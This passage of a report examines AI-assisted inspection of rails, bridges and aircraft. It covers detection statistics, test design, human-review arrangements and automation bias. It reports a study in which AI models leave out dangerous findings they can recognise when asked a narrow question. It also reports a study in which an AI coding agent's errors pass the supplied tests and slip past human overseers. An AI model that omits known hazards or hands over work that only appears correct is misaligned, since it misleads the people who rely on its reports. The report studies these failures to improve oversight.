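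UPS inspected the mount every 72 months. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* dates the last general and detailed visual inspections to October 2021. The bearing sits deep inside the mount, where problems are hard to spot without removing the engine. According to Insurance Journal's *UPS Never Required Detailed Inspection of Part That Failed in Louisville Crash* (2026), the maintenance contractor told investigators that UPS had required mechanics to check for corrosion but not for signs of bearing failure.

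Mechanics had also lubricated the pylon bearings during scheduled maintenance 17 days before the crash. The preliminary report does not establish whether any damage was visible by then. But an owner cannot assume that a failure will be caught just because someone regularly works near the part.

The lugs were not yet due for a more thorough inspection. The original limit was 19,900 cycles (one take-off and one landing each), but Boeing applied in 2014 to raise it to 29,260, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, agreed. The aircraft had flown 21,043 cycles when it crashed, so the original limit would have required an inspection before then. But even that limit was generous, because Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports that one operator's aircraft had a cracked lug after 6,058 cycles.

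Boeing learned of that cracked lug in 2007 but still concluded that a split bearing would not cause the joint to fail, and that if one lug broke the other would hold. Its letters to airlines in 2008 and 2011 did not mention the damage to lugs. An FAA adviser told the NTSB's hearing in May 2026 that Boeing had not reported the crack through its process for raising safety concerns with the regulator, and that the FAA might have decided differently if it had known.

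Investigators eventually found ten earlier bearing failures. Boeing had received reports of seven and the FAA of four. Only two had been reported to both and one to neither, so neither organisation could see the whole pattern. Staff at Audenshaw had failed to record earlier breakages properly, whereas in this case many of the records existed but were kept in different places, and the letters to airlines left out the most important detail.

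The companies disagree about who was responsible. UPS argues that it relied on Boeing's safety assurance, and that Boeing never added the new procedure to the approved maintenance schedule, which would have made it compulsory. UPS and the contractor both point out that Boeing described existing inspections as sufficient in its letter but also said that changes were warranted. Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged at the hearing that they had misunderstood the risk. Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator for both the NTSB and the FAA, told reporters that UPS, Boeing, the FAA and the contractor all had some role.

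As of early December 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause or published its final report. In closing remarks at the hearing, it said it hoped to finish by May 2027 at the latest (NTSB, 2026).

The remedy for aircraft still in service depends less on finding damage in time. Operators such as FedEx must now replace the bearings every 4,000 cycles and inspect the mounts more often. UPS retired its MD-11s after finding split bearing races on three more of them.

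Using a camera for the same task would not have closed this gap. Software trained to find corrosion on the mount could have done so better than every mechanic and still missed a displaced race, because it had no category for one. An owner that copies its existing inspection instructions into the specification for an AI system will also copy their omissions.

Neither RAIB nor the NTSB has attributed the accident it investigated to AI replacing human inspectors. These two investigations cannot show whether such an accident has happened elsewhere.

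### Slopes that can fail without an alarm

Fixed sensors can also have coverage gaps. On 3 November 2025, a passenger train derailed at Shap, in north-west England, after hitting a landslip, causing at most minor injuries. Heavy rain had overwhelmed the drainage, and water had entered the slope beside the track. RAIB says in its annual report for 2025 that it issued urgent safety advice that December, warning that monitoring equipment beside Network Rail's tracks may not detect slope failures in some circumstances. Staff may therefore not get the data they expect when making safety decisions, particularly in extreme weather. RAIB was still investigating the derailment when it published the report in June 2026.

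When there is no alarm, people in a control room have difficulty telling whether the slope is stable or is failing in a way that the monitor does not cover. An owner that visits a slope less often because it has monitors needs to find out which slope movements would not raise an alarm, and take some other precaution against those, such as running trains more slowly during heavy rain.

### AI that leaves out what it was not asked about

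General-purpose AI models introduce a different problem, which is that they may be able to recognise a hazard but not mention it because they were asked about something else. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested this with 64 written radiology cases. Each described a lung nodule, a small spot that may be cancer, alongside an unrelated and dangerous finding such as air trapped around a lung.

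Four models received each case under three different instructions. One asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, another told the model to report only the nodule, and an open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings. Two AI judges then decided whether each answer mentioned the dangerous finding. For each case, Shin defines the gap as

gap = R<sub>open</sub> − R<sub>task</sub>

where R is 1 if the answer reports the finding and 0 if it does not. The average for a model includes only cases in which it reported the finding under the open instruction. This separates what the model left out from what it could not recognise. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned the dangerous finding.

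| Model | All significant findings | Detailed work-up of the nodule | Only the nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

The results in the last column are the least surprising, since that instruction forbade the models to mention anything else. The results for the detailed work-up request are more worrying because GPT-4o left out 92 per cent of the dangerous findings, even though the request contained no such ban and resembles what a busy user might write.

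Shin found a similar effect with pictures. He pasted a disc or a yellow star onto chest images and asked four models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When he asked them to describe everything, the four models reported the star in 79 to 96 per cent of answers.

More capable models did not reliably avoid the problem. In 24 of the written cases, GPT-5 omitted the dangerous finding from every valid answer to a narrow instruction, although many of its answers were empty and did not count. Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted nearly all of the dangerous findings, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported between 83 and 96 per cent of them. An owner whose supplier switches to another model should therefore repeat any test of what the system leaves out, even if the new model is better at the assigned task.

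People can also miss things they are not looking for. Shin cites an experiment in which 83 per cent of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla added to the scan. In the US highway bridge study, only a few inspectors reported collision damage they had not expected. Keeping people in an inspection therefore gives some protection against missing problems outside a narrow task, but how much depends on what their instructions and time allow them to look for.

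The experiment is only indirect evidence about infrastructure because it used written cases and chest images, none of which involved rails, aircraft or bridges. The effect was weaker in a further 36 written cases about driving, where the hazards were more obvious. The 12 original images included two accidental duplicates and two that were not X-rays, but removing them did not change the direction of the results. Both AI judges were also among the models tested, and no panel of radiologists checked their decisions.

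Many inspection systems also work differently from the models Shin tested. Software that sorts images into a fixed list of defects cannot describe a hazard outside that list, whatever instruction it receives, so its owner needs the coverage table to find hazards missing from the list. If a system takes written instructions, the owner can also repeat Shin's comparison on their own images, once with the normal instruction and once with an open request to report anything unsafe.

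As one remedy, Shin had a second model read each case and the first model's report to look for dangerous omissions. The second model recovered every missing finding in 24 cases, but it also raised a false alarm in three of 24 cases that contained no dangerous finding beyond the nodule. At that rate, 10,000 sound images would give reviewers 1,250 extra alerts, though 24 cases are far too few to estimate the rate well. An owner could limit the extra work by running this open-ended check only on a random sample of images and on every image from places where parts have failed before.

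## Testing whether the AI detects rare defects

A system that can recognise a type of defect may still miss many examples of it. Measuring how many it misses requires real examples, which are scarce on well-maintained railways and bridges. Overall accuracy is no substitute for this measurement. If one image in 10,000 shows a defect, a system that never reports anything scores 99.99 per cent, while a system that finds every defect but raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of sound images scores about 99 per cent. A buyer who compared only these scores would choose the system that finds nothing.

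Researchers nevertheless often report accuracy. The survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) lists image classifiers for rail and fastener defects with accuracies of about 95 per cent or more. It also lists a drone-based detector of missing fasteners with 98 per cent precision, which means that 98 per cent of its reports were correct. Precision does not measure misses. A system that reported only 50 of 100 missing fasteners and raised one false alarm would also have 98 per cent precision.

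High accuracy can also hide many false alarms. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test on concrete bridges in which the software was about 90 per cent accurate but classified most surface irregularities as cracks. A buyer needs separate figures for the probability of detection (POD) and the false-alarm rate.

### How many defects a test needs

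Suppose a system misses a share m of all defects. The chance that it still finds every one of n independent test defects is (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>. A perfect score is good evidence only if a system with too high a miss rate would rarely achieve it. For 95 per cent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

(1 − m)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − m) is close to −m when m is small, m is about 3/n. A system that finds all 100 defects in a test could therefore still miss up to about 3 per cent of defects in service.

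To support a probability of detection (POD) of 90 per cent, the test has to rule out a miss rate above 10 per cent. A system that misses exactly 10 per cent of defects has a 5.2 per cent chance of finding all of 28 defects and a 4.7 per cent chance of finding all of 29, so the test needs 29 defects to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The table lists the number of defects needed for higher targets and for tests that allow one or two misses.

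| POD to support with 95% confidence | Defects needed if none missed | If one missed | If two missed | Images containing enough defects for a no-miss test, at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 290,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 590,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 | about 3 million |

Good systems often fail small tests. A system with a true POD of 95 per cent has only a 23 per cent chance of passing a test that requires it to find all 29 defects. Its chance of passing rises to 41 per cent if the test has 61 defects and permits two misses.

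The buyer should set the number of defects and permitted misses in advance and ask about earlier attempts. A system with a true POD of 90 per cent will probably fail any single 29-defect test, but it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts with fresh defects.

The calculation also assumes that the defects are independent. Ten photographs of one cracked sleeper are closer to one defect than to ten.

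False alarms are easier to measure because images without defects are plentiful. If a system raises no false alarms on 3,000 of them, the same rule puts its false-alarm rate below about 0.1 per cent. Even at that rate, it could raise ten false alarms for every real defect if 1 image in 10,000 shows a defect.

### POD curves for AI

A POD curve combines results from defects of different sizes, so the tester doesn't need 29 defects of each size. Kompanets and colleagues follow guidance to use at least 60 results when fitting one. The usual summary is a<sub>90/95</sub>, the defect size that the system detects 90 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence.

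Kompanets and colleagues trained a neural network on photographs from routine bridge inspections. They then tested it on 239 photographs in which inspectors' marks on the steel showed the length of the crack. The team set a very low threshold because a person can easily dismiss a false alarm but may never learn of a miss. The network missed about 10 per cent of the cracks and raised false alarms in 20 per cent of the images. The fitted curve, with crack length a in millimetres, was

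ln[p/(1 − p)] = −1.890 + 0.858 ln a

This gives a 50 per cent chance of detection at 9 millimetres and a 90 per cent chance at 117 millimetres. Both lengths are best estimates, and an a<sub>90/95</sub> would be longer than 117 millimetres. The next table compares the curve with the one for Purdue University's close-range inspectors and with one the certification company DNV GL recommends for visual inspection.

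| Crack length | AI on photographs | Purdue inspectors | DNV GL curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| 50 mm | 81% | 62% | 57% |
| 100 mm | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| 150 mm | 92% | 92% | 79% |
| 300 mm | 95% | over 99% | 88% |

The AI does better on short cracks and the Purdue inspectors do better on long ones, although Purdue's longest crack was under 140 millimetres, so the last two rows extend its curve beyond the data. The method that misses less damage therefore depends on which cracks are present. Kompanets and colleagues simulated both methods on cracks drawn at random from assumed distributions. When the average crack was 37 millimetres long, the AI missed 20 per cent of the total crack length, and inspectors, as modelled by the Purdue curve, missed 34 per cent. When the average was 372 millimetres, the AI missed 3.7 per cent and the inspectors 1.7 per cent.

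Image resolution also made a large difference. In the team's fitted model, the POD for a 50-millimetre crack is 95 per cent at 17 pixels per millimetre, 76 per cent at three, and 61 per cent at one and a half. For their example camera, the team's formula gives distances of about 0.5, 2.7 and 5.3 metres for these resolutions (the paper's text gives 7 metres for the last). A drone that has to keep its distance in gusty wind could therefore miss many cracks that it would detect close up.

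This test probably overstates how well the AI finds cracks. All 239 photographs show cracks that an inspector had already found, whereas Purdue's inspectors had to search for every crack on the frame, including one that all 30 of them missed. The marks beside the cracks and the places where inspectors had scraped off paint to expose a crack's tip may also have helped the network. Because every test photograph contained a crack, the 20 per cent figure does not measure how often the network would raise a false alarm on sound steel.

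### Where the test defects come from

Archives of inspection images contain real dirt, rust and lighting, but their known defects are the ones somebody noticed. IBM Research's *How IBM built an AI model to discover railroad defects* describes an archive of about 600,000 images of Norwegian track, few of which showed defects. To find more examples for training, the team ran unlabelled images through an earlier version of the model and labelled the places it flagged. This saves a lot of work, but a test set built the same way would leave out the defects that the earlier model missed. The team also looked where defects were more likely, such as near stations, where trains brake and accelerate. This is a better way to collect test defects because it does not depend on the software.

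The project covered only the defect types with the best data. IBM Research says the model detects ten defects but lists only nine objects, two of which, rail welds and insulated joints, are normal parts of the track. A buyer should therefore check which defects a model detects as well as how many.

Specimens with manufactured defects are expensive, and those made for one part may not suit another. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, note that a change of alloy often requires a new study, and that different loads can produce different flaws and so require new specimens. Testing clean specimens in a laboratory can also leave out the effects of dirt and awkward lighting.

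Simulation is a cheaper way to test detection. Xia and colleagues generated X-ray images of a weld containing 105 artificial cracks and had five inspectors examine the images twice. Differences between the cracks affected detection more than differences between the inspectors did. Tilting a very narrow, easily visible crack by a few degrees could make it disappear from the image. A test of AI therefore needs many different cracks rather than repeated runs on the same few images. *Application of MAPOD to Handheld Ultrasonic Rail Flaw Inspection* (Bruzek, Einbinder and Tunna, 2026) investigated a similar combination of physical models and trials for rails.

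A simulation cannot test whether a system detects the kinds of defect its designers left out. For example, Xia and colleagues simulated only open cracks that reached the surface. If pictures of damage are pasted onto photographs of sound surfaces, the software may also learn to recognise the pasting. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *J-DDL*, used such images to train an aircraft inspection system but tested it only on real ones. They warn that synthetic images may not reproduce real lighting and surface textures. Simulated defects are useful for exploring which defects a system is likely to miss, but the decision to pass a system should depend on how well it detects real ones.

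### Wrong labels and familiar images

A test compares the software's reports with people's labels for the images, and those labels can be wrong. For *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a collection of infrastructure images, several non-experts labelled the same pictures. Their agreement was only 25 per cent on a standard measure of recognition, mainly because they disagreed about whether a defect was there. The team concluded that a majority vote could not replace expertise.

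Suppose a set of images has 100 real defects, but the labellers mark only 80. The AI finds 76 of those 80 and four of the 20 that the labellers missed. The test will give a POD of 95 per cent when the true figure is 80 per cent, and it will count the four extra finds as false alarms.

Labelling sound images as defective matters more when defects are rare. If one image in 10,000 has a defect and labellers wrongly mark 0.1 per cent of the sound images, about 10 of every 11 defect labels will be false. An expert should therefore check every defect label, if possible against the object itself.

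Test images can also be too similar to the training images. Cameras on trains and robots take many nearly identical pictures, and *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that models memorise near-copies as well as exact ones. In *AI-Based Culvert-Sewer Inspection* (2026), the images came from video frames taken several seconds apart, but a robot that had stopped moving could record the same view twice. Removing training images that were too similar to the test images reduced the training set from 8,561 images to 2,922. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), which uses pictures of computer hardware, dividing the images at random would have left 75 per cent of the test images with a near-copy in the training set.

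The remedy is to put all the images of a given bridge, aircraft or stretch of track in either the training set or the test set, never both. In *Leveraging Autonomous Train Operation Cameras for Rail Track Monitoring*, Miltiadous (2025) did this with 1,610 image patches from 71 track sequences. The best system scored 0.993 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and detection, but performance varied with how the sequences were divided. Miltiadous therefore recommends testing in more conditions and with expert-verified labels.

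If the AI will inspect the same track every year, images from a later year are also a fair test. IBM developed a model for Norway's rail authority with images from 2023, and the authority was checking it on images from 2024 and 2025.

### When the camera, weather or material changes

A system can perform well on one kind of image and poorly on another. *Evaluation of a UAS-based Bridge Inspection Framework* (Bartczak, Bassier and Vergauwen) describes software trained to find exposed reinforcement bars using 2,000 photographs from conventional bridge inspections. On 43 images from a public collection, it scored 0.70 on a measure combining precision and detection. On 18 drone images, it found only 42 per cent of the exposed bars, even though the team had adjusted its settings using those same images. Drone photographs usually show smaller defects against busier backgrounds.

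Surface and lighting matter too. In Iowa State University's *Demonstrating the Use of Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (Drones) Capabilities and Data* (2025), people judged how visible hairline cracks were in drone images of a new bridge deck. Most of the visible cracks on smooth concrete were easy to see, while rough concrete had more that were difficult to see. There were too few cracks on rough concrete in shadow to draw a conclusion. Tests of AI can also have too few examples of some conditions, and an overall score will not reveal this.

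A system can detect 93 per cent of defects overall and still miss half of those on wet rails, for example if it finds 88 of 90 defects on dry rails and five of ten on wet rails. To support a 90 per cent probability of detection (POD) in a single condition, a test that allows no misses needs 29 defects, so testing four conditions separately takes 116. If the owner cannot find enough defects on wet rails, it can keep human inspection for wet days until it has the evidence.

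### Results from a bridge and an aircraft

Bartczak and colleagues also tried their system on a concrete bridge near Ghent, Belgium. The software flagged 16,822 possible defects in 1,282 drone images of the underside. The team removed those outside the relevant parts of the bridge and merged those close together, which left 1,813 candidates. Human review confirmed 66 of them, including 24 exposed bars and five cracks. The other 96 per cent were false alarms, often joints, dirt or spider webs.

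The review took 4.25 hours, excluding the flights and the 28.6 hours of computer processing for the 3D model. The first pass took about eight seconds per candidate. The low threshold also let the software find types of damage it had not been trained to detect. But the team had not yet compared the results with the latest conventional inspection report, so the number of missed defects is unknown.

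Huang and colleagues' system inspects a fighter aircraft using cameras and laser scanners on a frame that moves around it. In one comparison, the system reported 87 defects in 28 minutes, while an experienced inspector reported 31 in 3.1 hours. The paper does not state how many of the 87 were real or whether they included the inspector's 31.

In a separate test on real photographs, the system found 64 per cent of all damage and 60 per cent of cracks. Only 52 per cent of its crack reports were correct. The paper gives an overall precision of 71 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with its other results, because precision was lower for ten of the 11 damage types and only about 25 per cent for peeling paint, one of the more common types. According to *Techno-Economic analysis for Smart Hangar inspection operations* (2025), visual inspections of aircraft aim to detect cracks of at least 12.7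 millimetres. The test results do not show whether the system meets that standard, because they are not broken down by defect size.

| Test | Real defects | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kompanets and colleagues, steel bridge photographs | 239 | about 24 | in about 48 photographs |
| Bartczak and colleagues, concrete bridge | 66 confirmed | not measured | 1,747 of 1,813 candidates |
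| Huang and colleagues, fighter aircraft | not confirmed | not measured | not measured |

A field trial can estimate how many defects the AI misses if inspectors and the AI examine the same structure without seeing each other's results. If inspectors find 40 confirmed defects and the AI reports 30 of them, its estimated probability of detection is 75 per cent. This estimate is likely to be too high, because defects that are hard for people to see are often hard for the AI as well, and defects that both miss are not counted.

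### Failures that raise no alert

A system that passed its tests can later stop detecting defects without anyone noticing. A dirty lens, a skipped section of track or a faulty software update can produce a report with no defects, which looks the same as a report on undamaged track.

When defects are rare, the owner may take a long time to notice that the AI has stopped detecting them. If defects occur independently and a working system finds an average of k per run, the chance that it finds none on a given run is e<sup>−k</sup>. With an average of one defect every two runs, a working system will find nothing on 61 per cent of runs. The chance that it finds nothing on every run falls to 5 per cent only after six runs, which is half a year if runs are monthly.

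A quicker check is to count things that should always be there. IBM's model recognises rail welds and insulated joints, so a railway could compare the joints the model detects with a list of known joints. If several are missing, staff should check the camera and the location data before relying on the run. The railway could also track the total number of alerts, since a sudden fall in false alarms may mean the images have become blurred.

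The owner can also run the system regularly over a section of track with known defects. Pavemetrics, which makes track scanners, describes a US trial in which the system ran repeatedly over an 8-mile loop, in both directions, with deliberate changes for it to detect. The measurements agreed between runs 99.28 per cent of the time. This figure shows consistency rather than detection, because a system that missed the same broken clip on every run would still be perfectly consistent.

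To find skipped sections, staff need to compare the planned locations with the usable images. At the Belgian bridge, the drone had to stay clear of the pillars, which left part of the underside without enough coverage. Poor images can create gaps too. *Cracks in the Foundation* discarded blurred and badly exposed pictures before labelling them, which is reasonable when building a collection, but discarding an image during an inspection leaves a place uninspected. If 3 per cent of the images are unusable and the POD is 90 per cent on the rest, the inspection will find only about 87 per cent of the defects. The inspection report should list places without usable images as uninspected, not sound.

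Before accepting a software update, the owner should run the old and new versions on the same stored images and compare the results defect by defect. The new version might find 92 of 100 defects, up from 90, but miss six that the old one caught. If all six are broken rails, the update has made the inspection worse. The owner should withhold some of these images from the supplier so that the supplier can't train the software on them. The owner should also run this test when the camera, image compression or alert threshold changes.

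### What a buyer should ask to see

- The number of separate defects in the test, by type and size, with every miss and false alarm.
- A POD curve with its a<sub>90/95</sub>, and results for the buyer's own inspectors on the same defects.
- Where the test defects came from, who confirmed them and whether inspectors' marks are visible in the images.
- How the supplier kept images of the same bridge, aircraft or track out of both the training and test sets.
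- Separate results for each camera, distance, surface and type of weather, including the conditions with too few defects to judge.
- The alert threshold used in the test, when the supplier chose it and whether the system will use the same one in service.
- The results of all earlier tests, including the ones the system failed.
- An example of an inspection report that lists unusable images and skipped places.
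- A trial on the buyer's own equipment, with confirmed defects that the supplier has not seen, and the right to repeat it before each software update.

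## Choosing where the human check sits

A person usually reviews an AI alert before a repair is made, so an owner has to decide what that person will look at. People can review only the images the AI flags, inspect first and let the AI check their work, inspect separately from the AI, or review the flagged images plus a sample of the rest. Costs vary about a hundredfold across these arrangements, and each tends to miss defects at a different point.

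### Four arrangements for a million images

Suppose a railway's cameras take a million images, 100 of which show a defect. The AI detects 95 per cent of the defects and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the defect-free images. It therefore flags 95 defects and 9,999 defect-free images, a total of 10,094. Reviewers confirm 90 per cent of the defects that reach them, which is 85.5 on average. They wrongly dismiss the other 9.5, and nobody looks at the five defects that the AI did not flag.

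Two of the arrangements also require people to search every image. In the example, they find 70 of the 100 defects without help, slightly more than the 65 per cent that Purdue University's bridge inspectors found. They spend eight seconds on each image, about as long as each candidate from the Belgian bridge took on the first pass.

| Arrangement | Images people look at | Hours of looking | Defects found on average |
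|---|---|---|---|
| People review flagged images only | 10,094 | 22 | 85.5 |
| People inspect first, AI checks afterwards | 1,000,000, then about 10,000 alerts | about 2,240 | 95.7 |
| People and AI inspect independently | 1,000,000, then about 10,000 disagreements | about 2,240 | 95.7 |
| People review flagged images plus 1% of the rest | 19,993 | 44 | 85.5 |

The 95.7 is the sum of the 70 defects people find themselves and 90 per cent of the 28.5 that only the AI finds. The calculation assumes that people and the AI miss defects independently, which is optimistic.

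**Reviewing only flagged images** takes by far the least time of any arrangement. In this example it takes about 1 per cent of the time people would need to search alone, and it finds more defects. Its characteristic failure is that nobody checks for defects the AI misses, including any type of damage that is not on the software's list. Most of the defects missed in this example, however, are lost at the review, where people dismiss 9.5 real ones. A second reviewer who judged the flagged images without seeing the first reviewer's answers could recover up to 8.6 of these in another 22 hours. That would bring the total found to about 94, close to the result of searching all million images.

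Reviewers can also accept false alarms. If they accept even 1 per cent of them, maintenance staff will make 100 unnecessary site visits, more than they make to real defects.

**When people inspect first and the AI checks afterwards,** inspectors can still notice damage that nobody trained the software to find, and they stay in practice at finding it. The AI then gives them a second chance to catch what they missed. The typical failure is that inspectors stick to their first answer and dismiss a correct alert, particularly when nearly all alerts are false.

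**Independent inspection** costs about the same if people search the same images. But the person can instead be a patroller on the track, who has a different view from the camera's and may be able to touch the parts. Someone else settles the disagreements. This suits an owner that already has both kinds of inspection and wants to learn what each one misses. It fails when some defects are difficult for both, or when the person settling disagreements gets used to siding with the inspector.

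**Adding a sample of unflagged images** to the human review takes little extra work and lets people check some of what the AI has passed, but a sample with no defects can be falsely reassuring.

### How little a random sample reveals

The 989,906 unflagged images contain five defects. A 1 per cent sample of them, about 9,899 images, contains 0.05 defects on average, so a missed defect will appear in the sample in only about one survey in 20. If the railway surveys its track every month, that is about once every 20 months, and the reviewer may still overlook the defect.

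Finding no defects in the sample rules out very little. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, finding none in 9,899 images is compatible with up to 300 defects among all the unflagged images, three times as many as the whole survey contains. Even if the AI began to miss half of all defects, the sample would have only a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one of them.

The sample would have to grow to a fifth of the unflagged images to include one missed defect per survey on average, and people would need 440 hours to review it. An owner can find more misses in the same time by choosing images more likely to contain them, such as those that scored just below the alert threshold or show places where parts have failed before. These images can't be used to estimate the overall miss rate directly, because they are not typical. Some of the sample should still be random, since a defect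 of an unfamiliar type may get a very low score.

### When two checks miss the same defects

Two checks are often less than twice as good as one. If a person misses 30 per cent of defects and the AI misses 5 per cent, multiplying the two rates gives 1.5 per cent, or 1.5 of the 100 defects. This is correct only if the AI is no more likely to miss a defect that the person has missed. The general formula is

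P(both miss) = P(person misses) × P(AI misses, given that the person missed)

In practice, dirt, shadow and awkward angles make some defects hard for both the person and the AI to see. In the next table, the overall miss rates are the same, but 20 of the defects are hard to see. Within each row, the person and the AI miss defects independently.

| | Defects | Missed by person | Missed by AI | Missed by both |
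|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | 80 | 12 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Hard to see | 20 | 18 | 4 | 3.6 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 5 | 3.75 |

The two checks together now miss 3.75 defects instead of 1.5, because the AI misses 12.5 per cent of the defects that the person missed, compared with 5 per cent of all defects. An owner who knew only the overall rates would expect 1.5 missed defects, when the actual number is two and a half times as high.

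*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which people, alone or in pairs, searched 320 noisy images, meant to resemble mammograms, for a letter E hidden in one image in ten. People working alone found 40 per cent of the letters, and pairs found 71 per cent. The pair members' errors were close to independent, since multiplying their individual miss rates predicts that together they would find about 73 per cent. Two independent people who each found 40 per cent would together find only 64 per cent, but the pair members did somewhat better individually than the people working alone.

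These pairs did not see each other's answers, and the letters probably varied less in difficulty than cracks do. It is harder to make two checks independent when both depend on one photograph. A second reviewer may notice a crack that the first overlooked, but neither can see one hidden behind a pillar. Another camera angle, a different sensor or a hand tool protects better against missing a hidden crack than a second reviewer of the same photograph does.

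### How AI advice changes what people find

People who see the AI's answer can also make the same errors it does. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to overlook what it fails to flag. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which incorrect computer prompts made readers of medical images miss cancers they had identified without help.

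Dratsch and colleagues tested how far radiologists follow wrong advice. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated. The simulated AI was also wrong much more often than any system an owner would be likely to accept. The experiment is therefore better evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experts than of how often they would mislead a bridge reviewer.

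Experience gave more protection in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined scans, some of which the AI had falsely marked as showing a bulging artery. Inexperienced readers judged 63 per cent of the falsely marked scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers judged 63 per cent unremarkable both with and without the AI. This gives owners a reason to have experienced inspectors review alerts, especially where a false alarm would close a line or ground an aircraft.

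In the closest experiment to infrastructure inspection, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Half of them worked alone, and the others received images that a robot had apparently already checked and marked for defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the task and then missed five. People checking after it found an average of 3.3 of those five, while people working alone found 4.2.

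Both groups uncovered nearly all of each board, so the people working with the robot may have looked in the right places but paid less attention. An owner therefore can't tell from viewing records alone whether a reviewer has examined an image properly.

If these rates carried over to the million-image example, people who searched every image, with the AI's marks visible, would find 3.3 of the AI's five misses. That is worse than 4.2 but better than flagged-only review, which would find none. The rates could easily be lower in real inspection, where defects are much rarer and shifts are longer.

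The loss also does not always occur. In a second experiment, Cymek let some people see marks that supposedly came from a human partner. When the marks stopped appearing, these people found 3.05 of the nine remaining letters, against 3.21 for people working alone, a difference that could easily be chance. They also raised fewer false alarms. It is unclear whether the two experiments' results differ because one partner was a robot.

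Bridge owners may soon have to decide whether inspectors should see an AI's marks while working in the field. Caltrans' *Human-centered Steel Bridge Inspection enabled by Augmented Reality and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a headset and tablet tool, still in development, that overlays suspected cracks on the inspector's view of the steel. Trials of the tool could compare inspectors with and without the marks, and count the cracks that the AI misses separately.

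### People overseeing an AI agent

People can also overlook an AI's errors because its finished work looks correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In a third of the tasks, the agent made an error that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers told participants that passing these tests did not guarantee correct code, and participants could read the code, run their own tests or question the agent before handing it over.

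They failed to fix 43 of 71 such errors, or 61 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Most had made some effort to check:

| What participants did | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 |
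| Recognised the error from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more errors in other ways. Many of the unsuccessful checks were too general, such as rerunning the task's example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a bill. A test with no refund would pass, but one with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error.

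Knowledge of the subject helped more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17 per cent, but people who often used AI agents did no better than others. Participants fixed more errors in the second half of the study, after seeing their earlier results, although practice may explain part of the improvement.

Reviewing code differs from reviewing photographs. A programmer can run a new test in seconds, while a photo reviewer may need to send someone to the track. The study's errors were also far more common than defects are in inspection, most participants were not experts, and some said the stakes felt low. The most transferable finding is that a general look is a weak check. A reviewer who has to answer "Are both screw heads level with the plate?" is more likely to find a raised screw than one deciding whether an image looks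 fine. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test such specific questions, so an owner would need to try them on known defects.

### Trials in breast cancer screening

Mammography provides much larger trials of people and AI working together. Radiologists, like track reviewers, search many normal images for a few dangerous findings. In the German and Swedish programmes that ran the trials, two radiologists normally read each examination.

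The German study, called PRAIM, used an arrangement close to "people first". *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared about 261,000 women whose images were read by at least one radiologist using AI support with 201,000 whose images were read without it. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the software displayed an alert prompting the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, and these led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

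After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled no more women for further tests. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers, although the other radiologist reading the same images might have caught some. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

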